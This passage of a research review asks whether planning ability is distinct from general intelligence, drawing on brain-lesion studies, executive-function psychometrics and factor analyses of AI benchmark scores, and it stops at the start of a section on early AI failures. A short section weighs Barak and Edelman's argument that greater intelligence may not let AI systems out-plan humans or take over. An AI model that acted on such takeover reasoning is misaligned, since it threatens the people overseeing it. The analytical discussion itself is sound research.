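One study of fluency after frontal damage lists four earlier studies in which fluid intelligence explained fluency deficits and one in which it did not. Language may account for some of the disagreement. In the study's own sample, patients with damage to two areas of the left frontal lobe that help produce speech scored about 6 on an age-adjusted fluency scale, while other frontal patients scored about 11. A study with few such patients would be more likely to find that a loss of fluid intelligence fully explains the fluency deficits.

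The dispute affects whether we should expect planning to be a separate process. Duncan's group attributes most deficits on classical executive tests to one general loss, and treats multitasking and social cognition as exceptions. Shallice and Cipolotti think that executive tasks involve several distinct processes, and a separate planning process would fit easily with that view. But deficits on the fluency and Stroop tests do not show that a separate planning process exists, because neither test requires anyone to arrange a series of actions towards a goal.

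Rule-breaking has more to do with plan execution. In the fluency test that Cipolotti and colleagues used, proper names were against the rules, so "Samantha" was an error for the letter S. An error counted as rule-breaking only if the patient clearly understood the rule. Patients with left frontal damage broke the rules 2.3 times on average, compared with 1.0 for those with right frontal damage and 0.7 for healthy people. The number of errors was not reliably related to fluid intelligence, although a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed in a sample this size.

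Patients with frontal lobe damage make the same kind of error on the Multiple Errands Test and on tower tasks. These results suggest that a person may lose track of rules without losing much reasoning ability.

### Three lifelike tasks

If low fluid intelligence does not explain poor performance on the Hotel task, these patients may have lost a specific ability to organise behaviour. Smith and colleagues tested this idea on 32 patients and 30 healthy people of similar age and education. The patients had damage in various parts of the brain, mostly from strokes and tumours, and 14 had damage only in the frontal lobes. On the Culture Fair test, the patients had an average IQ of 96 and the healthy people 107.

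Everyone then did three tasks. The first was a shorter version of the Hotel Task, which gave them nine minutes for three sorting jobs, such as putting name tags in alphabetical order. A clock faced away from them, but they could turn it round whenever they liked.

In the Situations task, people read 12 short stories about everyday life. After each story, they answered three questions, one each about social judgement, emotion and what to do. Each question had a right answer, a plausible but inferior one and a clearly wrong one.

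The Switch Time task tested whether people become absorbed in one job and forget to leave it, a possible problem in the Hotel Task. A picture and an incomplete word appeared on a screen, and people judged either whether the pictured object would fit in a shoebox or whether adding the letter "a" would complete the word. The cue for which judgement to make was subtle, so that a switch would not be obvious. A blue square was always on the screen, and its left or right corners were slightly rounded to indicate the picture or the word. The same judgement came up 4, 6 or 12 times before a switch. If absorption is the problem, patients should have particular trouble switching after a run of 12.

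The patients did worse on all three tasks:

- On the Hotel Task, their times were off by 335 seconds, compared with 158 for healthy people.
- On the Situations task, they got 17% of answers wrong and took 10.6 seconds over a correct one, compared with 12% and 7.0 seconds.
- On the Switch Time task, they were 0.66 seconds slower to switch after 12 repetitions than after 4, while healthy people were no slower.

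All these differences remained significant with fluid intelligence held constant. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at the patients with purely frontal damage, except that the difference in wrong answers on the Situations task was no longer significant after the correction.

On the Hotel Task, fluid intelligence predicts only about 42 of the 177 seconds that separated the groups. Measurement error is unlikely to account for the rest, because even if a fifth of the variation in Culture Fair scores were noise, fluid intelligence would still predict only about 53 seconds. Within each group, fluid intelligence accounted for about 12% of the variation in Hotel scores, so some people with good fluid intelligence must manage their time badly on this task. This supports the possibility claim, at least for plan execution.

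Smith and colleagues then looked at whether the damage fell in the multiple-demand network or the *default mode network*, a set of regions that are less active during many tasks than at rest and more active when people daydream or think about themselves. The default mode network seemed a good candidate because it may help people keep the wider context of an activity in mind, and because it includes a large area on the brain's inner surface near the frontal pole, which the 2010 study had linked to the Hotel deficit.

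But the amount of damage to the default mode network had almost no relationship with any of the scores. Damage to the multiple-demand network and the total amount of damage did not reliably predict them either. Slow switching was related to damage outside both networks, but the patients with the worst switching had lesions in scattered places, as did the six patients who did worst overall for their level of fluid intelligence.

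Patients' performance on the three tasks was also mostly unrelated. The only significant correlation was 0.43, between slow answers on the Situations task and slow switching. Smith and colleagues conclude that lifelike tasks probably do not measure a specific control process that only complex behaviour requires. Such tasks combine so many mental processes that damage to many parts of the brain can disrupt them, for different reasons in different patients. For example, one patient might lose track of time, while another sorts slowly and wants to finish the pile.

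This counts against a single planning faculty that brain damage can remove while sparing everything else. It also fits the suspicion that patients fail at errands because errands demand more of the brain than an IQ test does. But if the simplest version of that explanation were right, people with larger lesions would do worse, and in this study they did not.

The evidence against a common planning ability is weaker than the evidence that fluid intelligence does not explain the deficits. With 32 patients, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant. The correlation between Hotel scores and slow answers on the Situations task was 0.31, which is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.6. Scores from a single short session are also imprecise, which weakens any correlation between them.

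Of the three tasks, only the Hotel Task required people to divide their own time between several goals. In the Situations task they picked from ready-made answers, and in the Switch Time task a cue marked every change. People could have a distinct ability to schedule their own actions, and lose it through brain damage, even if these three scores were not strongly correlated, because two of the tasks hardly require that ability.

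## Correlational studies of people without brain damage

The number of healthy people who score well on intelligence tests but plan poorly depends heavily on how strongly intelligence and planning ability correlate. Suppose that planning ability, like IQ, follows a bell curve. Among people with an IQ of 130, about one in four would be a below-average planner if the correlation were 0.3, about one in 15 if it were 0.6, and fewer than one in 50,000 if it were 0.9. Published correlations between intelligence and executive function cover this whole range, largely because researchers measure executive function in different ways.

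### Which executive functions go with intelligence

Any single test of executive function also measures other things. A person's score on the Stroop test, for example, depends partly on how well they see colours and how fast they speak. In *The Nature and Organization of Individual Differences in Executive Functions*, Miyake and Friedman (2012) describe how they get around this by giving people several tests that look different but should require the same ability, then using statistics to extract what the scores have in common. Psychologists call the result a *latent variable*.

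Miyake and Friedman concentrate on three functions:

- *Updating* is replacing old information in working memory with new. In one test, letters appear one at a time and the person keeps saying the last three.
- *Shifting* is switching between tasks. The person sorts objects by colour or by shape, depending on a cue, and the score is the time they lose when the cue changes.
- *Inhibition* is holding back an automatic response. Something flashes on one side of a screen, and the person has to look at the other side to catch a brief arrow.

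Planning is not one of the three, so these studies measure only processes that planning probably uses. A strong correlation between those processes and intelligence would not show that planning itself correlates with intelligence.

In the group's first study, of 137 young adults, the correlations between the three functions ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 (reported in Anderson, 2017, *Binet's Error*). Friedman, Miyake and colleagues then found that only updating predicted fluid intelligence or acquired knowledge (2006, *Not all executive functions are related to intelligence*). They concluded that intelligence tests miss some kinds of control that intelligent behaviour probably requires.

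The group's newer model divides the abilities differently, into a common component that all the tests share and two smaller components specific to updating and shifting. It has no separate component for inhibition, because inhibition correlates almost perfectly with the common component. Miyake and Friedman think the common component is the ability to keep a goal in mind and use it to guide behavior, which is also a large part of executing a plan.

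*A cognitive neurogenetic approach to uncovering the structure of executive functions* cites work by Friedman's group in which intelligence correlated 0.51 with the common component, 0.49 with updating and −0.24 with shifting. In the paper's own sample of 924 young adults, who took Raven's matrices, the correlations were weaker, at 0.32, 0.14 and −0.07. If the components are independent, as the model assumes, they account for about 56% of the variation in intelligence in the Friedman group's results and 13% in the paper's own sample.

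The highest correlations come from children. Engelhardt, Mann and colleagues (2016), in *Strong Genetic Overlap Between Executive Functions and Intelligence*, gave 12 executive tests to 811 twins and triplets aged 7 to 15. Individual tests correlated with IQ at 0.06 to 0.45, but the common factor behind the 12 tests correlated at 0.71 with IQ and at 0.91 with g, the factor behind the four intelligence subtests. The same data can therefore support very different answers, depending on how much noise the analysis removes. Half of the tests involved working memory or updating, which might have inflated the overlap, but leaving out the three working memory tests made little difference.

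Researchers can also use twins to estimate how far the same genes affect both abilities. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait, genes probably contribute to it. In *Individual Differences in Executive Functions Are Almost Entirely Genetic in Origin* (2008), Friedman's group estimated that genes account for 99% of the variation in the common factor, and reported that general intelligence does not fully explain this factor. Engelhardt and colleagues note that the genetic influences on IQ and on the common factor correlated at 0.57 in that study, which tested IQ at 16 and executive function at 17. In their own younger sample, they found no genetic influence on g separate from executive function.

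The two abilities may be harder to tell apart in childhood, and there is better evidence for a difference in adults. Hatoum and colleagues (2022) searched the genomes of 427,037 people and found that common executive function and IQ overlap genetically but have different genetic links to psychiatric disorders. However, *Relations Between Cognitive Abilities and Measures of Executive Functioning* (2005) analysed one sample of 328 adults and another of nearly 7,000, and found that most of the executive measures were strongly related to reasoning and perceptual speed. This casts doubt on whether they measure anything distinct in healthy people.

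### Tower tests and card sorting

Tower tests, the usual way of measuring planning, come in two main versions. In the Tower of Hanoi, the person moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take at least seven. The Tower of London uses three coloured balls and three pegs, which can hold three balls, two balls and one ball. The person rearranges the balls to match a picture in as few moves as possible. *Planning abilities of children* describes a version with 12 problems, in which a child scores three points for solving a problem on the first attempt, two on the second and one on the third.

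These puzzles require people to look ahead because the obvious move is often wrong. With three discs in the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution starts by putting the smallest disc on the target peg and takes it off again two moves later. Someone who dislikes undoing apparent progress will get stuck. This may be why Miyake and colleagues (2000) found that, of their three functions, inhibition was most strongly related to Tower of Hanoi performance.

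Tower scores rise with fluid intelligence, but it is less clear how closely. Shakeel and Goghari (2017), in *Measuring Fluid Intelligence in Healthy Older Adults*, found a significant correlation between a tower test and Raven's matrices in 93 people over 65. In a sample that size, any correlation above about 0.2 is statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that the relationship is strong.

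A more direct measure of planning horizon gives similar results. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* compared about 50 younger and older adults on a task that estimated how many steps ahead each person looked. This depth correlated at 0.37 and 0.32 with two tests used as indicators of fluid intelligence. But the older adults did worse on every measure, and once the analysis included age group and speed, neither test predicted planning depth. The correlations may therefore reflect ageing more than any special link between intelligence and looking ahead.

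Even a precise figure for tower tests would cover only part of planning. *The Effects of Adult Ageing and Culture on the Tower of London* describes successful planning as ordering the steps, carrying them out, monitoring progress and dealing with unexpected events. Nothing unexpected happens in a tower puzzle, and the patients with frontal pole damage showed that people can do well on one and still be bad at planning a trip.

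Card sorting is a useful comparison because far more studies report its correlation with intelligence. In *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence*, Kopp, Maldonado and colleagues (2019) combined 72 samples from 47 studies, including some samples of patients. They found low to medium-sized correlations for every card-sorting score they could examine. Working memory seems to correlate more strongly with intelligence, since *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* cites an average correlation of 0.48 from another meta-analysis.

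Kopp and colleagues conclude that card sorting may be partly separable from intelligence. This is a little surprising, because holding fluid intelligence constant removed the card-sorting deficit in the patient studies. Card-sorting scores were also no more closely related to fluid intelligence than to verbal intelligence, although fluid intelligence has the special role in Duncan's account. However, Engelhardt and colleagues' data show how much correlations between single test scores, like these, can understate the relationship between the underlying abilities.

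### Goal neglect

Sometimes a person understands a rule, can repeat it when asked, and still does not follow it. Duncan calls this *goal neglect*. Neurologists first noticed it in patients with severe frontal damage, but it also happens to healthy people when a task has enough rules.

Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, studied it in 88 adults with Culture Fair test IQs from 76 to 139. Each person did two tasks with five rules each. In one, pairs of animal photographs appeared with two symbols between them, and the rules determined which key to press for each kind of display. The researchers explained the rules one by one, questioned the person about all of them, and repeated this until every answer was right. The person then had about two seconds to respond to each display.

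On average, people got only 56% of their responses right. Duncan and colleagues counted a rule as neglected if someone followed it less than a quarter of the time, and this happened with 28% of rules. In 65% of these cases, the person could still state the rule correctly at the end.

Scores on the rule tasks correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.57, while scores on four ordinary tests of short-term and working memory correlated with it at 0.35 to 0.45. Leaving out the rules that people could no longer state did not change the rule-task correlation, so forgetting does not explain it. Allowing for measurement error in both the rule tasks and the fluid intelligence test raises the correlation to 0.69.

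Duncan's earlier experiments suggest a reason. People neglect a rule more often when the instructions contain many other rules, even if they know the others won't apply to the current block of trials. So the difficulty of the current trials can't fully explain the neglect. Duncan and colleagues think that people turn instructions into a mental program, and that parts of a complicated program get lost. This fits Duncan's view that fluid intelligence depends on breaking a complex activity into simpler steps.

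These results count against the view that intelligence and plan execution are separate. Keeping to rules is part of carrying out a plan, and people who failed to do so tended to have lower fluid intelligence. But even a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half the variation unexplained. The rule tasks also show a new display every two seconds, whereas the Hotel Task requires people to remember for several minutes that they should move on. Hotel Task scores were only weakly related to fluid intelligence.

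### ADHD, questionnaires and tests

Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) involves lasting inattention, impulsiveness or restlessness. Doctors diagnose it mainly from how a person behaves in daily life. An adult with ADHD and a high IQ is therefore a possible example of good reasoning with poor self-management, without brain injury.

Executive tests may miss a deficit in highly intelligent adults with ADHD. Because scores on these tests correlate with IQ, an adult with ADHD and an IQ of 130 could get an average score that is still low for their IQ. To detect the deficit, researchers would have to compare such people with equally intelligent adults who don't have ADHD.

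The tests are also only modestly related to problems of this kind. Miyake and Friedman report that common executive function correlated at −0.35 in their twins with *behavioural disinhibition*, a general tendency that they link to attention deficits, risk-taking, conduct disorder and drug use. The genetic influences on the two correlated more strongly, at −0.63. With a correlation of −0.35, nearly a quarter of people two standard deviations above average for disinhibition would have better than average executive function.

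Questionnaire scores agree with test scores even less. *Executive Functions and Impulsivity Are Genetically Distinct and Independently Predict Psychopathology* compared the two in samples of 749 and 761 adult twins. The traits measured by questionnaire included lack of premeditation (acting without thinking ahead) and lack of perseverance. Earlier studies had found only low correlations between this sort of self-report and laboratory tests, even though both traits sound like failures of planning. Shakeel and Goghari likewise found that scores on a questionnaire about everyday mental slips did not predict fluid intelligence in their older adults.

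One reason is that many executive tests are unreliable. The score is often the difference between two reaction times, so it contains the random error from both. Two of the three inhibition tests that Engelhardt and colleagues used had reliabilities of 0.36 and 0.40, where 1 would mean no random error. If a test with a reliability of 0.4 and a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.85 measure abilities that truly correlate at 0.5, their scores will correlate at only about 0.29.

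Noise can't be the only reason, because the twin study used latent variables for executive function and still found it genetically distinct from impulsivity. In a test, the examiner's instructions help people, as they helped the patients in the case reports. But a questionnaire asks what people usually do when nobody is watching and they may be bored. Their answers also depend on how well they know themselves and whom they compare themselves with. For example, an accountant with very organised colleagues may call herself disorganised.

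Laboratory tests can still be relevant to everyday behaviour. Miyake and Friedman's group showed toddlers a glitter wand and told them not to touch it for 30 seconds. Those who showed more restraint between 14 and 36 months scored 0.6 standard deviations higher on common executive function at age 17. But they scored lower on the component specific to shifting, perhaps because people who hold on to one goal find it harder to change to another.

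### Why leaders are not the most intelligent people

In late 2022, Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the people who run countries and large companies are not exceptionally intelligent, although one might expect them to be if long-term planning depended heavily on intelligence. They inferred that greater intelligence may do little to improve AI systems' long-term planning.

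Barak and Edelman compare business and politics to weather forecasting. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one at predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a day several months away, both do about as well as the historical average. Similarly, they think superior reasoning helps a great deal with medium-range problems, such as designing a bridge, but much less with a ten-year strategy, because too many unpredictable people and events intervene.

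As evidence, they cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to men's later occupations:

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
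| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

A score 0.85 standard deviations above average is equivalent to an IQ of about 113, which is higher than that of about 80% of people. Barak and Edelman say that if this kind of ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

But companies don't choose chief executives for their planning ability alone. Ambition, contacts and skill with people also matter, and selecting for each lowers the average intelligence of those who get the job. Suppose that the heads of large companies were the top 0.1% of people for overall leadership talent. Their average intelligence score of 0.85 would then imply a correlation of about 0.25 between intelligence and that talent. This is weak, but the correlation between intelligence and planning could be much stronger.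 The table also shows that chief executives of larger companies tend to be more intelligent, as one would expect if intelligence still helped with bigger decisions.

The averages also can't show diminishing returns. To show those, researchers would have to find that a leader with an IQ of 140 has less of an advantage over one with an IQ of 120 than a leader with an IQ of 120 has over one with an IQ of 100.

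Another objection is that most people's planning abilities may be so similar, compared with what is possible, that success depends on luck and circumstances instead. Differences in intelligence among executives would then matter little, but a system far outside the human range could still have a large advantage.

Barak and Edelman do not expect a second leap like the one from other animals to humans. They draw a comparison with computing, where any machine above a certain threshold can in principle run any program and is then limited by its total resources. Humans passed the threshold long ago, and they can add to their resources by working together and using AI tools. However, an AI system might also have enormous resources, so the argument still depends on how soon the future becomes too unpredictable for more resources to help. If that point comes very soon, even a perfect planner would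 gain little from planning far ahead, whether or not planning is separate from intelligence.

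## Statistical analyses of AI benchmark scores

Researchers now look for a counterpart of g in AI systems by treating models as test-takers and *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks, as tests. If good planning comes with general ability, a model's scores on other tasks should predict its scores on planning tasks.

### How the methods find hidden abilities

The data form a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component accounts for this share of the total variation:

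$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

If every pair of five benchmarks correlates at 0.71, the first principal component explains 77% of the variance. It would still explain 20% if the five benchmarks were unrelated, so a large share is less impressive when it comes from only a few benchmarks.

*Factor analysis* is similar, but assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that benchmark. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains that a principal component can include some of this error, whereas factors account only for the variation that benchmarks share. With either method, researchers have to decide how many dimensions are real. They often use parallel analysis, which generates many random tables of the same size and keeps only the dimensions that explain more variation than 95% of their random counterparts.

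*Item response theory* usually starts from individual questions instead of total scores. The simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a right answer is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when an AI model's ability equals the question's difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. More complex versions give each AI model several abilities.

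Researchers name the dimensions these methods find by looking at which tasks have the most weight on each one, because the methods don't show what a dimension is. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) warns that dimensions from this kind of exploratory analysis are products of the analysis, not hypotheses that the data could have refuted. A dimension named "agentic" may therefore have little to do with planning.

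### Evidence for a single factor

The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one general score per AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this score predicts a model's individual benchmark scores well. Epoch also ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Hard science questions (0.30) and competition mathematics (0.28) had only slightly higher weights than Balrog, a set of games (0.27), and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software (0.23).

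In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's notes on the analysis swap these two figures, apparently by mistake.) So a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark. Epoch's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the figures do not show how well planning correlates with the rest.

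Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger factor. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% for g in people. The small number of benchmarks partly explains the high figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that accounted for almost 70%. Krakauer also cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), in which a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models.

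There is clearly a general capability factor, but it has limited bearing on the lag and scaling claims. Suppose four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a general test and 5, 7, 9 and 11 on a planning test. The two tests correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the variation. Yet the planning scores are much lower and have risen a tenth as fast, though whether this is slow progress depends on how hard each extra point is to get. A strong general factor means that models that do better than others on one test tend to do better on other tests too, but they may still do poorly on some tests and improve faster on some than on others.

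### Release date and model size

Among children aged 5 to 12, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. A similar effect occurs in AI benchmark scores because newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose average scores on two tests rise by 20 points a year, and individual models' scores vary around their year's average with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently on each test. The two sets of scores are then uncorrelated within any one year, but they correlate at 0.83 in a sample with equal numbers of models from four consecutive years.

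Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges this problem and says that it helps to explain the high correlations for time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank similarly on almost any benchmark. This is unfortunate for studying planning, because time horizons come closer than most benchmarks to measuring performance on long tasks.

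Krakauer controlled for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below the line. The first component then accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%, and the five benchmarks still correlated at 0.71 on average. So release date inflates the general factor but does not explain most of it.

Models with the same release date can also differ greatly in size, meaning the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined scores on 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns removed the effect of size.

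Kearns argues that the dominant factor in studies like these is largely a proxy for model size. In a conventional factor analysis of the same data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. When the analysis included size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But Kearns had also rescaled the scores for this second analysis, and the rescaled scores gave almost the same split (41% and 37%) without any information about size. The dominant factor therefore seems to disappear mostly because of the rescaling.

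Correcting for date and size can also remove too much. If newer and larger models do better because they have more of some general ability, the correction removes part of that ability's effect. The corrected figures show only whether a model that beats others of its age or size on one task also tends to beat them on the other tasks, and the evidence so far suggests that it does.

### Signs of further dimensions

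Epoch's analysis found a second component, which was borderline significant by parallel analysis. Its large positive weights were on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). Its large negative weights were on two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the component's name, "Claudiness".

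This component may not measure planning, even though agentic tasks take many steps. A model can get a high score on it by being bad at vision. Agentic tasks also require familiarity with software, and very hard mathematics problems have a negative weight, although a general planning ability would presumably help with them too. Many models also had no score on many benchmarks. Epoch filled these gaps using the scores of similar models, and a component this small might depend on how it did so.

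In Krakauer's analysis, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer thinks the share fell because developers had begun to specialise. However, each period had only seven models with complete data, and no second component in either period passed the permutation test, a version of parallel analysis. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, so some models may have been near the maximum on the easier benchmarks, which would weaken the correlations even without specialisation.

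Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that the five benchmarks then correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average, which he interprets as trade-offs between skills. But subtracting a factor with nearly equal weights on five benchmarks forces the remainders to add up to about zero, which makes their average correlation about −0.25 even without trade-offs. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics, programming and science, and none was designed to test planning.

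In August 2026, other researchers used a version of item response theory to extend Epoch's index from one ability to four. They also included groups of people as test-takers, from average humans to committees of experts. They named the four abilities fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering benchmarks). In the benchmarks that define the agentic ability, such as SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, a model works through a long task. The analysis predicted left-out scores far better with four abilities than with one.

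In these results, the best models' agentic ability lagged behind their scientific knowledge but not behind their fluid intelligence. The models were already above every human group on scientific knowledge, but were only just reaching the level of a skilled generalist on the agentic axis. Their fluid intelligence was also at about that level, and the researchers expected them to overtake the best human groups sooner on agentic tasks than on abstract puzzles. If general intelligence means solving novel problems, these results show no lag.

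The analysis had scores for only 6% of the cells in the table, or about six per test-taker, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of axes. To get one set, the researchers had to assume that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones at everything, and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis, which would mean that models were about to overtake all of them. The assumption about new releases also makes the analysis a poor test of the scaling claim, because it assumes some of the improvement that the test is meant to detect.

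### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch offers two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

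If the contingent explanation is right, planning improves only as fast as developers train it. A high correlation between planning and general ability in today's models could then disappear when a company builds a model mainly to answer questions. If the deep explanation is right, that model would still plan fairly well.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about g. Some regard it as a real capacity that causes people to do well on many tests, while others think it merely summarises abilities that overlap or help each other develop. The question is harder to settle for AI because developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models and can train for them.

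*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that there might be a deep factor because all current language models learn by predicting internet text, and this shared training may affect their scores more than anything developers do later. This is only a hypothesis, and it is less convincing for agents with extensive reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task.

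Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that Claude models were still better at software engineering than their general scores would predict. But the gap in mathematics may be closing, as the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores. It is hard to say which explanation this favours without knowing how much Anthropic trained these models on mathematics.

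One test would be to check whether scores on a benchmark of an unusual skill that developers have not trained their models on correlate with the general factor. Epoch points out that outsiders don't know which skills developers have trained, and that benchmarks tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmark. Training a model on one skill and testing it on others would be more informative than any correlation.

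### Benchmarks that test planning separately

Most of the benchmarks in these analyses credit a model for a correct final result, which may require planning, knowledge, accurate calculation or all three. In *From Atomic to Agentic*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these abilities by scoring planning, the execution of single steps and the correction of errors in mathematics problems. They found that models with similar final accuracy could differ considerably on each part.

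Kuang and colleagues' planning results are hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 85 for drawing up a whole plan but 41 for choosing the next step of a partly finished solution, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 84 and 49. They conclude that nearly all models are much worse at deciding what to do next than at planning in advance, but five of the 11 models in their main comparison scored higher on the next step. The two scores are also not comparable. A language model judged whether each plan was logical and complete, whereas the next step had to resemble the one in a reference solution, even though there may be several good ways to continue a proof.

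Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for separate abilities within planning. They used 1,040 questions from ACPBench Hard, a benchmark that describes small worlds with exact rules. In one world, aeroplanes carry packages between places, some of which have airports. The questions are of eight kinds, with 130 of each. Some kinds are about single steps, such as which actions are possible now, what an action would change, and which step of a plan would fail. Others are about what could ever happen, such as which facts could become true, which actions can never become possible, and what every successful plan has to bring about along the way. For instance, an aeroplane can never be unloaded at a place without an airport, because it cannot get there.

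Huang and colleagues compared statistical models with one to four abilities and preferred one with two abilities, in which the probability of a right answer is a product:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1-b_1)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_2-b_2)}}$$

With this formula, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the two parts are 0.99 and 0.10, the AI model answers correctly slightly less than 10% of the time, and raising 0.99 to 1 makes almost no difference. If abilities and difficulties were added together instead, the same model would be right about 92% of the time.

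Questions about single steps depended mainly on θ₁, which Huang and colleagues call *operational reasoning*. Questions about what could ever happen depended mainly on θ₂, which they call *structural enumeration* because it requires a model to work through the possible states of the world. They tested AI models from three families, with up to 27 billion parameters. For each one-unit increase in the logarithm of model size, operational reasoning rose by 4.34 units and structural enumeration by only 0.07. Letting models reason at length before answering also improved operational reasoning but not structural enumeration. This looks like good evidence for the scaling claim, at least for part of what planning requires.

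But the evidence for two abilities is fairly weak. The comparison between statistical models used only nine AI models, each under three conditions, making 27 test-takers. The two-ability model correctly predicted 86.1% of the held-back answers, compared with 84.7% for the single-ability model. Huang and colleagues also cite the Bayesian information criterion as evidence for two abilities. This criterion penalises a statistical model for every number it estimates, and the penalty grows with sample size. Their published figures imply that they used a sample size of nine. If they had used 27, the criterion would have favoured a single ability. A related criterion, whose penalty doesn't depend on sample size, still favours two abilities.

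Also, if θ₂ is about the same for every AI model, the second part of the formula only sets a ceiling on how often any model answers a given question correctly. That ceiling might reflect a property of the questions, such as how easy it is to give an incomplete answer, rather than an ability that models have or lack.

The results are also consistent with larger models being better at questions about what could ever happen. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly answered 57% of the questions about which facts could become true when it reasoned first. The figure in the study's comparison of answer formats was 29%, which seems to be an average over models. The formula multiplies its two parts, so a small model that misjudges single steps will also fail these questions, and a larger model's improvement on them can appear as a gain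 in operational reasoning. Even the Qwen model got only 7% of the questions about impossible actions right, which leaves little chance of detecting any improvement.

Huang and colleagues also tested what the models were missing. When they gave the Qwen model a complete and correct list of the facts that could become true, its score on those questions rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the world wrongly or missed some states. The model was therefore better at using the results of a systematic search than at setting one up, which fits the researchers' interpretation. However, similar help made little difference to the other two kinds of question about what could ever happen.

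It is also unclear how closely structural enumeration is related to looking far ahead. Questions with longer plans tended to be slightly easier on this dimension. Questions that asked for a next action towards the goal, which are the closest to planning, depended more on operational reasoning, the ability that grew with model size. The study may have found that small models are bad at proving what is impossible. That ability is useful for a planner but is not the same as choosing a good sequence of actions. The largest model tested was also far smaller than the leading AI systems, whose scores on classical planning problems are better evidence of whether this weakness persists.

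## Controlled tests of planning and of carrying out a given plan in AI models

A more direct way to measure planning is to give a model a problem with exact rules and check every step of its answer. Until about 2024, language models did so badly on these problems that many researchers thought the models could not plan at all.

### Early failures

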